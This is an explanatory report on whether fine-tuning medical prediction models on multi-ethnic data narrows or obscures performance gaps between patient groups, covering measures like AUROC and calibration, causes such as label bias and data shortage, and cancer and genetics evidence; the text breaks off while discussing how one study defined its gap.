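# Does fine-tuning medical prediction models on multi-ethnic data reduce or hide gaps between patient groups?

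## Clinical prediction models, patient groups and how gaps are measured

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate how likely they are to have or develop a condition. Some are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper. Many newer ones are neural networks, which contain thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the records of past patients.

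Those past patients are mostly of European descent. Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, cite figures for cancer genomics projects in which White patients supplied 91.1 percent of the samples, Asian patients 5.6 percent and African Americans 1.7 percent. A model trained on such data often does worse for other groups, partly because the data include few examples of them and partly because the link between a patient's data and the disease can differ between groups. One proposed remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on another, usually smaller, dataset from an under-represented group or a more diverse population. Researchers disagree about whether this closes gaps between patient groups or only makes them harder to see, partly because they measure different things.

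### What goes into a model and what comes out

Chest X-rays are a typical case for models that use images. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) start from Rad-DINO, a foundation model. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many specific tasks. Rad-DINO turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, and a small added network turns that list into a probability for each disease.

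Health records are another kind of input. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses the vital signs, admission notes and demographic details of patients in a US intensive care unit. After a patient's first 48 hours there, its model estimates the patient's risk of dying in hospital.

Genetic prediction models take a person's DNA as input, sometimes alongside clinical data. *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* (2024) uses both to distinguish people with lung cancer, prostate cancer or Alzheimer's disease from people without. *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities* (Kumar and Cui, 2026) simulates a simplified version of this kind of prediction. Each simulated person is a row of 3,000 genetic variants, each coded 0, 1 or 2 for the number of copies the person carries. The person's outcome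 is a weighted sum of those values plus random noise. The model has to learn the weights, which may differ between populations.

### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

These studies all sort patients into groups, but not always by the same property. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), a report from the US science advisory body, defines race as a sociopolitical construct for describing and ranking people, and rejects it as a valid biological concept. Ethnicity refers to a shared national or regional background and shared cultural, historical and social experience, and ancestry refers to a person's descent.

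Genetic ancestry is narrower than descent because most of a person's distant ancestors passed on no DNA to them. Researchers usually estimate it indirectly by measuring how similar people's DNA is, clustering the people who are most alike, and giving each cluster a geographic or ethnic name. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) traces much of the trouble with group labels to the naming step.

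Racial and ethnic categories overlap loosely with genetic ancestry. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,016 genomes from a US research cohort. Participants who identified as Black or African American had on average 83 percent African and 14 percent European ancestry, and about 1 percent of them had at least half European ancestry. Participants who identified as Hispanic or Latino spanned most possible mixtures of African, European and Native American ancestry. The National Academies advise geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation.

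Most clinical datasets record race or ethnicity, using a few administrative categories. Either the patient or someone else may have chosen the category. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes US hospital clerks who inferred race or ethnicity from a patient's surname or appearance. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (2025) reports that staff in England sometimes enter an assumed ethnicity, and that later records often repeat it. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3 percent of the health records and contradicted the census in another 8.0 percent, with the most contradictions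 among Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients.

Researchers can infer ancestry from the DNA in genetic datasets, but they don't always do so. Gao and Cui use inferred ancestry for one cancer dataset and self-reported ethnicity for another in the same paper. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark for medical imaging models, merges racial categories into White and non-White. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 studies in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* and counted race and ethnicity as one attribute because authors often didn't say precisely which they meant. So a gap between White and non-White patients in one study is a different quantity from a gap between European and African ancestry groups in another, even if both papers use the term "multi-ethnic" for their data.

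### Pooled training, separate training and fine-tuning

Pooled training, called "mixture learning" in some papers, trains one model on the combined data from several groups. Separate training ("independent learning") trains one model per group on that group's data alone. Transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning, reuses what a model learned from one population or task to build a model for another. It doesn't require a neural network. For example, *Improving accuracy in the estimation of probable dementia* (2025) fits one regression to a large dataset and another to a small one, and reduces the discrepancies between their coefficients.

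*Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice matters. It uses data from UK Biobank, a British volunteer cohort, on 472,120 White participants and 8,046 Black participants. Of the Black participants, 133 developed dementia. In pooled training, about 96% of the examples would be White. A separate model for Black participants would be trained on only about 80 dementia cases, because the researchers set aside two fifths of the data for tuning and testing. Fine-tuning starts from the model for White participants and uses those cases only to adjust it.

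The initial training works as follows. The network makes predictions for a small batch of patients, and the procedure computes how wrong they are and in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the error. It then moves every weight a little that way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model. Gao and Cui used a rate of 0.01 and batches of 20 patients from the European American group, and ran at most 100 iterations.

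To fine-tune a model, the developer starts from the pretrained weights, trains on the smaller dataset and lowers the learning rate. Gao and Cui lowered it to 0.002 and used batches of 10, while Kumar and Cui lowered it from 0.001 to 0.0001. A lower rate changes the weights in smaller steps, which preserves most of what the network learned from many thousands of patients while the weights adjust to the new group. Large steps on a few hundred patients could overwrite that earlier learning.

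Developers also choose which layers of the network can change. In full fine-tuning, all of them can. At the other extreme, developers freeze the rest of the network and train only a new last layer. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) trains a separate last layer for each patient group, while the groups share all the other layers. An intermediate method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original table of weights W fixed and learns a correction ΔW = BA, the product of two thin tables. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin tables are 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, the correction has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in W. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) uses LoRA to adjust only 0.06 percent of a model's parameters.

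Adjusting fewer weights makes a model less likely to memorise a small dataset, but also less able to adapt to a group whose disease looks different. The effect on gaps between groups is unclear. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) rates the evidence inconclusive. Gupta and colleagues froze Rad-DINO, compared three add-on networks, and found that better overall performance did not consistently come with smaller gaps.

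Gao and Cui, like Liang and colleagues, fine-tune a model for the smaller group and keep the original for the larger group. This cannot make results worse for the larger group, but a clinic must then know which group each patient belongs to, and its records may be wrong about that. A developer can instead fine-tune a single model on a more diverse population and use it for everyone, which can change results for every group.

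### The measures, on ten patients

Suppose a model gives ten patients the following risks, and a later test settles who has the condition.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Has the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | yes |
| 2 | 65% | yes |
| 3 | 55% | no |
| 4 | 50% | yes |
| 5 | 45% | no |
| 6 | 35% | no |
| 7 | 30% | yes |
| 8 | 20% | no |
| 9 | 10% | no |
| 10 | 5% | no |

Before a risk estimate can trigger any action, somebody must choose a **decision threshold**, the score above which the output counts as positive. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care system that produces a new estimate every five minutes and warns staff only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. In the example here, the threshold is 40 percent, so patients 1 to 5 count as positive.

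**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Four patients have the condition and the model flags three of them, so sensitivity is 75 percent. The **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. Six patients don't have it and the model flags two of them, so the false positive rate is 33 percent. If the threshold is lowered to 25 percent, the model also flags patient 7, who has the condition. This raises sensitivity to 100 percent, but the false positive rate rises to 50 percent.

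Sensitivity and false positive rate each mean little without the other. In *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026), a study of US public health insurance data, one model had a sensitivity of 87 percent for Native American members but a false positive rate of 92 percent, so it flagged nearly all of them. Both figures are unreliable because the test data included only 53 Native American members.

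**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four patients with the condition and six without, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Patients 1 and 2 score higher than all six patients without the condition, patient 4 scores higher than five and patient 7 scores higher than three. The model therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

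**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The top five patients have an average predicted risk of 60 percent, and three of them have the condition. The bottom five average 20 percent, and one of them has it. On this crude check, the model is well calibrated. If it halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the top five would have an average predicted risk of 30 percent, although 60 percent of them have the condition. A model can rank a group's patients well and still understate their risk.

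Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is 70 percent at the 40 percent threshold. It rises to 80 percent at a 60 percent threshold, even though the model then misses half of the sick patients, because accuracy gives equal weight to missed illnesses and false alarms.

### From a measure to a gap

A **performance gap** is the difference between groups in a particular measure, which always needs to be named. In Roller and colleagues' mortality model, AUROC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, a gap that looks small. The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. Prevalence may explain part of this larger gap, because this measure tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer, and 9 percent of Black patients died, compared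 with 13 percent of patients overall.

Studies also calculate the gap in different ways. *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* subtracts the smaller group's mean AUROC from the European group's. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) subtracts the worst group's AUROC from the best group's, so a noisy score from one small group can determine the result. Hoche and colleagues compare each group with all other patients. Studies may also use the same term for different measures. In Hoche and colleagues' list of measures, "equalized odds" means equal AUROC, whereas the Medicaid study uses the term for differences in sensitivity and false positive rate.

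A gap also doesn't always reflect how well the model suits a group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model performed substantially better for Black patients, who made up less than 5 percent of the sample, but the difference shrank when the researchers compared Black and White patients with similar characteristics.

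### When everyone gains and the gap grows

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a single model on more diverse data and measures its accuracy on 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (9,000) | 8,100 (90%) | 8,280 (92%) |
| Group B (1,000) | 700 (70%) | 710 (71%) |
| All (10,000) | 8,800 (88%) | 8,990 (89.9%) |
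| Gap between A and B | 20 points | 21 points |

Overall accuracy rises by almost two percentage points and improves in both groups, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 21 points. Group B makes up a tenth of the patients but accounts for 25 percent of the errors before fine-tuning (300 of 1,200) and 29 percent afterwards (290 of 1,010).

A developer could truthfully report that the worse-served group improved, but it would be false to say that the gap shrank. Conversely, if group A had fallen to 85 percent while B stayed at 70, the gap would have narrowed to 15 points without helping anyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps on chest X-rays in several models whose overall performance was substantially lower than that of the best ones, and warns that a uniformly weak model can look fair.

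Some published work conflates better performance across groups with smaller gaps between them. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* tested the effect of pretraining an X-ray model on synthetic images. On one hospital dataset, AUROC rose in seven of eight groups by sex and race or ethnicity, but the average gap barely differed from the baseline. The paper nonetheless credits the method with reducing gaps, on the grounds that all groups benefit.

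Accuracy tables cannot establish the further claim that **patients' health became more equal**. The ten additional correct results in group B may come from healthy people who avoid a false alarm, while many of the 180 in group A may be tumours that doctors now catch early. Hoche and colleagues distinguish model fairness, which concerns performance, from outcome fairness, which concerns health. The way a model is used can make the two differ. Staff may ignore alarms that sound too often, or trust the model most where it performs worst. A hospital can also use the model in a way that compensates for its weaknesses.

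Their intensive care model performed worst for neurological patients, giving warning before only 48 percent of their circulatory failures. After the researchers corrected the definition of circulatory failure for these patients in the data, the figure rose to 63 percent. The largest gap in sensitivity between clinical groups fell from 35 to 19 percentage points, although the model performed slightly worse for respiratory patients. The evidence usually stops at such measures of performance, and only monitoring on the wards could establish whether more neurological patients recovered.

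### The main views

Gao and Cui, and others who work on transfer learning, argue that fine-tuning narrows gaps because a small group benefits from what the model learned on a large one. Sceptics reply that adding diverse data has unpredictable effects and can leave a gap unchanged or widen it. Others argue that many gaps arise at the decision threshold, which a hospital can change without retraining the model. Still others think equal performance is the wrong goal, because a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the patients it serves best.

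## How training data can lead to worse predictions and unequal care

Whether fine-tuning can close a performance gap depends on what caused it. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main causes, with a way to diagnose each one and a remedy. Three matter most for fine-tuning. The training data may contain too few patients from a group. The same measurements may predict the outcome differently in that group, in which case a model trained on all groups together fits the majority. Or the recorded outcomes (labels) may be systematically wrong for the group. Fine-tuning is well suited to a shortage of patients, and it can correct for a real difference between groups if there are enough data to learn it from. It doesn't fix the problem of wrong labels unless someone corrects them first.

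### Who is in the data

According to figures that Gao and Cui cite, White patients supplied 91.1 percent of the samples in a set of cancer genomics projects, and Hispanic patients supplied 0.5 percent. The Cancer Genome Atlas, the US collection they used for most of their experiments, is more balanced. Its patients are 80.5 percent European American, 9.2 percent African American, 6.1 percent East Asian American and 3.6 percent Native American. But dividing them by cancer type and outcome leaves some groups very small. Of the 1,600 prediction tasks Gao and Cui drew up from this collection, only 447 had at least five African American and five European American patients with each of the two possible outcomes.

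Hospital records are also skewed toward White patients. *Subpopulation-specific Machine Learning Prognosis for Underrepresented Patients with Double Prioritized Bias Correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to predict which patients would die in hospital, using 14,681 records from MIMIC-III, a widely used US hospital dataset. White patients made up 70.6 percent of the data and Black patients 9.6 percent. Since 13.5 percent of all patients died, the network had perhaps 190 deaths among Black patients to learn from.

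Genetic studies are among the most skewed toward people of European descent. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a disease or trait. *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) estimates that people of European descent make up about 79 percent of GWAS participants but 16 percent of the world's population. Other counts are higher. The GWAS Diversity Monitor, an online tracker from the University of Oxford, reported 89.31 percent in March 2020 and later 95.67 percent, and *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* (2023) gives 95.2 percent for February 2023. The newest figure is 90.53 percent for mid-2025, from *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026).

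These numbers don't reliably show a trend, because people are counted again each time a new study uses their DNA. Every new analysis of a large European cohort therefore raises the European share, even if no new volunteers are recruited. The jump from 79 to 89 percent within a year also suggests that the counts follow different rules. Still, the European share is very high in all of them, and Pomales-Matos and colleagues see minimal progress for people of African ancestry over the past decade.

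### Too few cases from a group

Petersen and colleagues start from a standard way of splitting up a model's error for a group:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

A model trained many times, each time on a new random sample of patients, can give different predictions for the same patient. Variance measures how much these predictions differ. Bias is the distance between their average and the best prediction anyone could make from that patient's data. Even the best prediction has some error, called irreducible error, because the data do not fully determine who will fall ill.

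Having few cases mainly raises the variance of a model's estimates. Suppose 20 percent of the people in a group who have a certain test result also have the disease, and a developer estimates this share from patient records. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points with 5,000 patients and about 6 points with 50, so two hospitals with 50 patients each could easily get 14 and 26 percent for the same kind of patient. A neural network needs far more data because it has to estimate thousands of weights instead of one percentage.

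In Afrose and colleagues' hospital data, the network correctly predicted 61 percent of all deaths but only 50 percent of deaths among Black patients. A developer who looked only at its overall accuracy (85 percent) and AUROC (0.86) would have missed this gap. The small number of Black patients does not seem to be a sufficient explanation, because the same network correctly predicted 83 percent of deaths among Hispanic patients, who are also a minority in the data. In a second task, predicting five-year breast cancer survival, 81 percent of the training patients were White, yet the model correctly predicted a larger share of deaths among Black patients (74 percent) than in any other racial group. It did about as well for men as for women, although only 0.6 percent of the patients were men. Some of these figures are based on few deaths and may be partly noise.

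Petersen and colleagues explain why a model's predictions aren't necessarily worse for groups that are a minority in its training data. If the relationship between measurements and disease is the same in every group, the model can learn it from the majority and apply it to the minority. In their study of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, replacing some of the men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes. They suggest that the relationship is similar in men and women but easier to see in women's scans.

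The remedies they list for high variance are to gather more cases, choose a simpler model or regularise it, which means limiting how far its weights can move to fit a few patients. Fine-tuning acts much like regularisation because its small steps keep the weights close to those of the original model. But this also pulls the predictions for the smaller group towards those for the larger one. That is harmless if the groups are similar, but otherwise it reduces some variance by adding bias. Only more data from the smaller group will reduce both.

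### When the same measurements mean different things

Suppose a test result means a 10 percent risk of disease in group A and a 30 percent risk in group B. If a developer pools 900 patients with this result from A and 100 from B, 120 of the 1,000 have the disease (90 + 30). A model trained without any information that distinguishes the groups would therefore predict a 12 percent risk for everyone with this result, which is 2 points too high for A and 18 points too low for B. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only make the 12 percent estimate more precise. Equal numbers from both groups would give 20 percent, which is 10 points too high for A and 10 points too low for B.

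A flexible model could in principle avoid this by learning a separate rule for each group, if its inputs reveal the group. Medical images often do. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a study in which neural networks recognised patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model may still not learn separate rules, because training reduces the average error and the majority group contributes most to that average. In a study they cite, models trained mostly on chest X-rays from one sex did worse for the other sex than models trained only on that other sex, even though chest X-rays clearly reveal a patient's sex.

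Fine-tuning can help here. If the developer first trains on group A and then continues on group B, the predicted risk moves from 10 percent towards 30. The size of the shift depends on the number of patients from B and on the size and number of the training steps. If the clinic then uses the adjusted model for everyone, group A gets the wrong risk instead. Petersen and colleagues describe two solutions. The developer can keep a separate model for each group, which leaves less data for each, or can collect the measurement that explains the difference. For example, if group B has a higher risk because more of its members smoke, recording smoking may remove the need to know the group.

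It is hard to tell how often groups really differ in this way. Gao and Cui fitted a simple regression to each group in 224 of their cancer tasks and compared the coefficients. The median correlation between the coefficients for African American and European American patients was only 0.04. They take this as evidence that the relationship differs between groups, and their simulations show that pooled training produces a gap when such a difference is combined with unequal group sizes. But coefficients fitted to a handful of African American patients are mostly noise and would correlate poorly even if the true relationship were identical, so the measured difference is probably due in part to the shortage of cases.

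### Polygenic scores

Genetics offers a clearer case, because researchers know a good deal about why the same measurements predict differently. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries, and each w is a weight from a genome-wide association study. Martin and colleagues used weights from European participants to predict 17 traits, all body measurements or blood tests, in other people in UK Biobank. They measured accuracy as the share of a trait's variation that the score explained. Accuracy was lower than in Europeans by a factor of 1.6 in Hispanic or Latino people, 1.7 in South Asians, 2.5 in East Asians and 4.9 in Africans.

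Much of this loss would occur even if every variant had exactly the same biological effect in everyone. A study can only discover variants that are reasonably common among its participants, so a European study misses many that matter in other populations. Also, most variants in a score are only markers that lie near a causal variant. People tend to inherit the two together, but how strongly they are correlated differs between populations. If the correlation is 0.9 in one population and 0.3 in another, the marker captures 81 percent of the variation due to the causal variant in the first population and 9 percent in the second (the square of the correlation). Differences in environment and in the variants' effects add to the loss, and Martin and colleagues consider these much less predictable.

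Martin and colleagues also ran genetic studies of equal size in British and Japanese participants. The scores consistently predicted better in the population that had supplied the weights, whether British or Japanese, so the usual advantage for Europeans comes from the size of European studies. Further training on data from another population can adjust the markers' weights, but it cannot add variants that nobody has discovered or measured there. Martin and colleagues argue that statistical methods alone cannot overcome this and that other populations need genetic studies of similar size.

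The gap between ancestry groups remains. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which scores for cardiovascular disease had an AUROC of 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. Scores for congenital heart disease that drew on data from several ancestries still had the weakest association with the disease in people of African ancestry, with an odds ratio of 1.16, compared with 1.65 for Europeans and 2.75 for South Asians. AUROC and odds ratios are not comparable with Martin and colleagues' measure, so these results don't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2019.

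Accuracy also varies within groups. In a Los Angeles biobank that Pomales-Matos and colleagues describe, accuracy fell steadily as African American participants' DNA became less similar to that of the people whose data were used to set the weights. Accuracy for the most distant tenth of individuals was about a quarter of that for the closest. A score fine-tuned for "African ancestry" as a single group would therefore still predict much more accurately for some members than for others. Newer methods that combine data from several ancestries and recalibrate the scores for the target population improve prediction in under-represented groups, according to research that Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite from a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

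### When the recorded outcome is wrong

More data and better-adjusted weights help only if the labels are right. Petersen and colleagues distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. If radiologists occasionally misread X-rays at random, a model needs more examples but can still learn the correct relationship. Its measured performance will look worse than its real performance, because some predictions counted as mistakes are correct. Systematic errors, or label bias, are more dangerous because the model learns them. For example, doctors underdiagnose coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the small vessels of the heart that probably affects mainly women. If they missed half of the cases in women, a model that reproduced the records perfectly would estimate women's risk at half its true level, and testing it on the same kind of records would not reveal the error.

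The best-known case of label bias concerns access to extra care rather than diagnosis. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

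The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict the patient's medical costs in the next year, which serve as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

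Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference is $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care even when they have insurance, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and doctors' bias.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair was equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation relies on data about patients' actual illnesses in the year in question, which is not available when an algorithm makes its predictions, so it shows the size of the problem better than it shows what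 a new model could achieve. To test what a new model could achieve, they trained models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The health-based model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as those it selected accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost-based model.

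The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then retrained the model with the same sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

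Fine-tuning the original algorithm on more Black patients would not have achieved this. It already predicted their costs accurately, so further training on costs could only have made it better at the wrong task. Fine-tuning on corrected labels may help. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning skin disease models on images from more diverse patients, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, strongly reduced the differences in performance between skin tones. It's unclear how much of that improvement came from the more diverse patients and how much from the more reliable labels.

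### Telling the causes apart

Developers usually see only the data, which may fit several causes. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that a real difference between groups and a bias in how doctors refer or diagnose patients can produce datasets that look exactly alike. Suppose patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray have a recorded disease rate of 10 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. If the disease really is rarer in group B, fine-tuning on B's records corrects a pooled model that overestimates the risk. If doctors miss half of the cases in B, the same fine-tuning trains the model to miss them too. The training run looks equally successful either way. To tell which has happened, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a second test or a review of how each clinic diagnoses patients.

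Sometimes predictions are also inherently harder for one group. Breast tissue obscures parts of a chest X-ray, which Petersen and colleagues suggest is why models in the chest X-ray study did worse for women than for men on some diseases, even when trained only on women. This error is irreducible, so more training on the same kind of image won't remove it. A method that forces equal performance can only do so by making the model worse for men. The table lists Petersen and colleagues' diagnoses and remedies, along with what these imply for fine-tuning.

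| Cause | How to check for it | Remedy | What fine-tuning can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases, flexible model | Measure how uncertain the model is; see whether performance still rises as cases from the group are added | More cases, a simpler model or regularisation | Make estimates more stable by starting from another group's weights |
| Same measurements predict differently | Compare pooled, balanced and separate training | Separate models or additional measurements | Learn the group's own relationship, given enough cases |
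| Label bias | Ask medical experts; compare labels with other measures of health | Better labels or a different outcome | Nothing with the old labels; it may help with corrected ones |
| Harder prediction task | See whether performance levels off as cases from the group are added | Better measurements or a different task | Nothing, unless the new data include better measurements |

Petersen and colleagues warn that these checks are not guaranteed to work. Most of them also depend on correct labels, so a developer has to investigate label bias before trusting the other checks.

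### From a wrong prediction to worse care

A prediction harms a patient only if it changes what happens to them. If a model scores a sick patient too low, the patient may miss a referral or get a late diagnosis. If it scores a healthy patient too high, the patient may get a needless test or treatment. An error that leaves the score on the same side of the decision threshold may not affect the patient.

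The size of the harm depends on what happens after the model scores a patient. Suppose that two groups each include 100 patients with a cancer, and a model flags 80 of them in one group and 70 in the other. The model therefore misses ten more people in the second group. If doctors promptly diagnose half of those ten from their symptoms, the other five are diagnosed late. If earlier treatment would have saved one in five of those patients, the gap causes one death. Under other assumptions, the same ten-point gap in sensitivity could cause several deaths or none.

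Most of the evidence concerns models' predictions rather than the care patients received. Afrose and colleagues' network missed half of the deaths among Black patients, but it ran on old records and no doctor acted on its output. Ahmed, reviewing models that predict the risks of surgery, stresses that unequal error rates do not by themselves demonstrate harm. In one study in that review, which covered 112,077 patients, error rates differed between racial groups in all four models that predicted readmission after surgery for colorectal cancer. The researchers concluded only that the models might perform unequally if hospitals used them to direct care. Ahmed also cites research showing that few AI models for preventing surgical complications have entered routine use, despite high reported accuracy for many of them.

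Harm is easier to infer for tools that doctors do use. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, and doctors use such estimates when deciding on preventive treatment. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite an analysis in which a third of Black adults received estimates below 70 percent or above 250 percent of those for White adults with the same risk profile. Estimates that far apart can't both be right for people who are otherwise alike, unless race itself makes an enormous difference to risk. Some of these patients have probably gone without a useful drug or taken one they did not need, though the analysis did not count heart attacks or needless prescriptions.

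Pomales-Matos and colleagues measured a difference in the care patients received. Genetic tests for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, were inconclusive for 39.8 percent of patients from under-represented minorities and 24.6 percent of White patients. A plausible reason is the lack of reference data from those minorities. However, these tests interpret individual variants and are not prediction models, and the figures do not show what happened to the patients' health.

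Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to measuring harm from a prediction model. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score, and that the score determined who automatically qualified for help. Any resulting harm to Black patients' health is inferred from other research, which generally finds that care management programmes improve outcomes.

At this hospital, at least, doctors did little to correct the algorithm's error, although they had the final say for most patients and could see their records. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

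## Evidence for fine-tuning from cancer and genetic data

The evidence that fine-tuning narrows performance gaps comes mainly from cancer and genetics, where researchers have large datasets on people of European descent and small ones on everyone else. In the central study, Gao and Cui (2020) used pooled training, separate training and transfer learning on the same cancer patients and compared the results for African Americans and European Americans.

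### 224 cancer prognosis tasks

In each task, a neural network predicts whether a patient will go a set number of years without an event such as death or the return of the cancer. It uses either the activity of 200 genes or the levels of up to 189 proteins. One task, for example, uses protein levels to predict whether people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, will survive for three years.

Gao and Cui found 447 tasks with enough patients and kept the 224 in which a pooled network reached an AUROC above 0.65 on the two groups together. African Americans made up 6 to 25 percent of the patients in these tasks, with a median of 12 percent.

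They ran six experiments on each task. In each experiment, they split the patients into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated until they had tested on every part. They repeated this 20 times with different random splits. The table gives the results across all 224 tasks.

| Training | Test patients | Mean AUROC | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Both groups | 0.72 | 0.71 |
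| Pooled | European American | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Pooled | African American | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Separate | European American | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Separate | African American | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Transfer learning | African American | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Separate training performed worst for African Americans, at 0.58, because each network had so few patients to learn from. Transfer learning performed best, at 0.69.

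### Three ways to transfer

"Transfer learning" in that table covers three methods. Two of them are forms of fine-tuning.

One is the ordinary kind, which trains on European American patients first and African American patients second.

The other form of fine-tuning begins with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. Gao and Cui corrupted part of each patient's measurements and trained the network to restore them after compressing them through a layer of only 64 nodes. This requires the network to learn which genes or proteins tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't require survival data. Gao and Cui then replaced the half of the network that reconstructs the input with an output layer and trained the result on African American outcomes. The method never uses European American outcomes, which could be an advantage if the same measurements predict survival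 differently in the two groups.

The remaining method, domain adaptation, trains on both groups together. The network assigns each patient a position in an abstract space and predicts the outcome from that position. Training minimises

(1 − γ) × prediction error + γ × (alignment penalty + separation penalty)

The alignment penalty grows with the distance between patients from different groups who had the same outcome. The separation penalty applies when patients from different groups who had opposite outcomes are closer together than a fixed margin, which Gao and Cui set at 0.3. γ weights these penalties relative to prediction error. Each African American patient can be paired with every European American patient, so even a few African American patients yield many pairs.

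For each task, Gao and Cui reported whichever of the three methods had the highest AUROC. Their main result therefore applies to transfer learning in general, and fine-tuning alone may have performed worse.

### How much of the gap closed

Gao and Cui found an AUROC gap of more than 0.05 in 142 of the 224 tasks, and transfer learning reduced 125 of these gaps. (They report this as 88.7 percent, but 125 out of 142 is 88.0 percent.) How much this result matters depends on how they define the gap. For each group, they average the AUROCs from pooled and separate training, then take the difference between the two groups' averages. After transfer learning, they subtract the new African American score from the same European American average.

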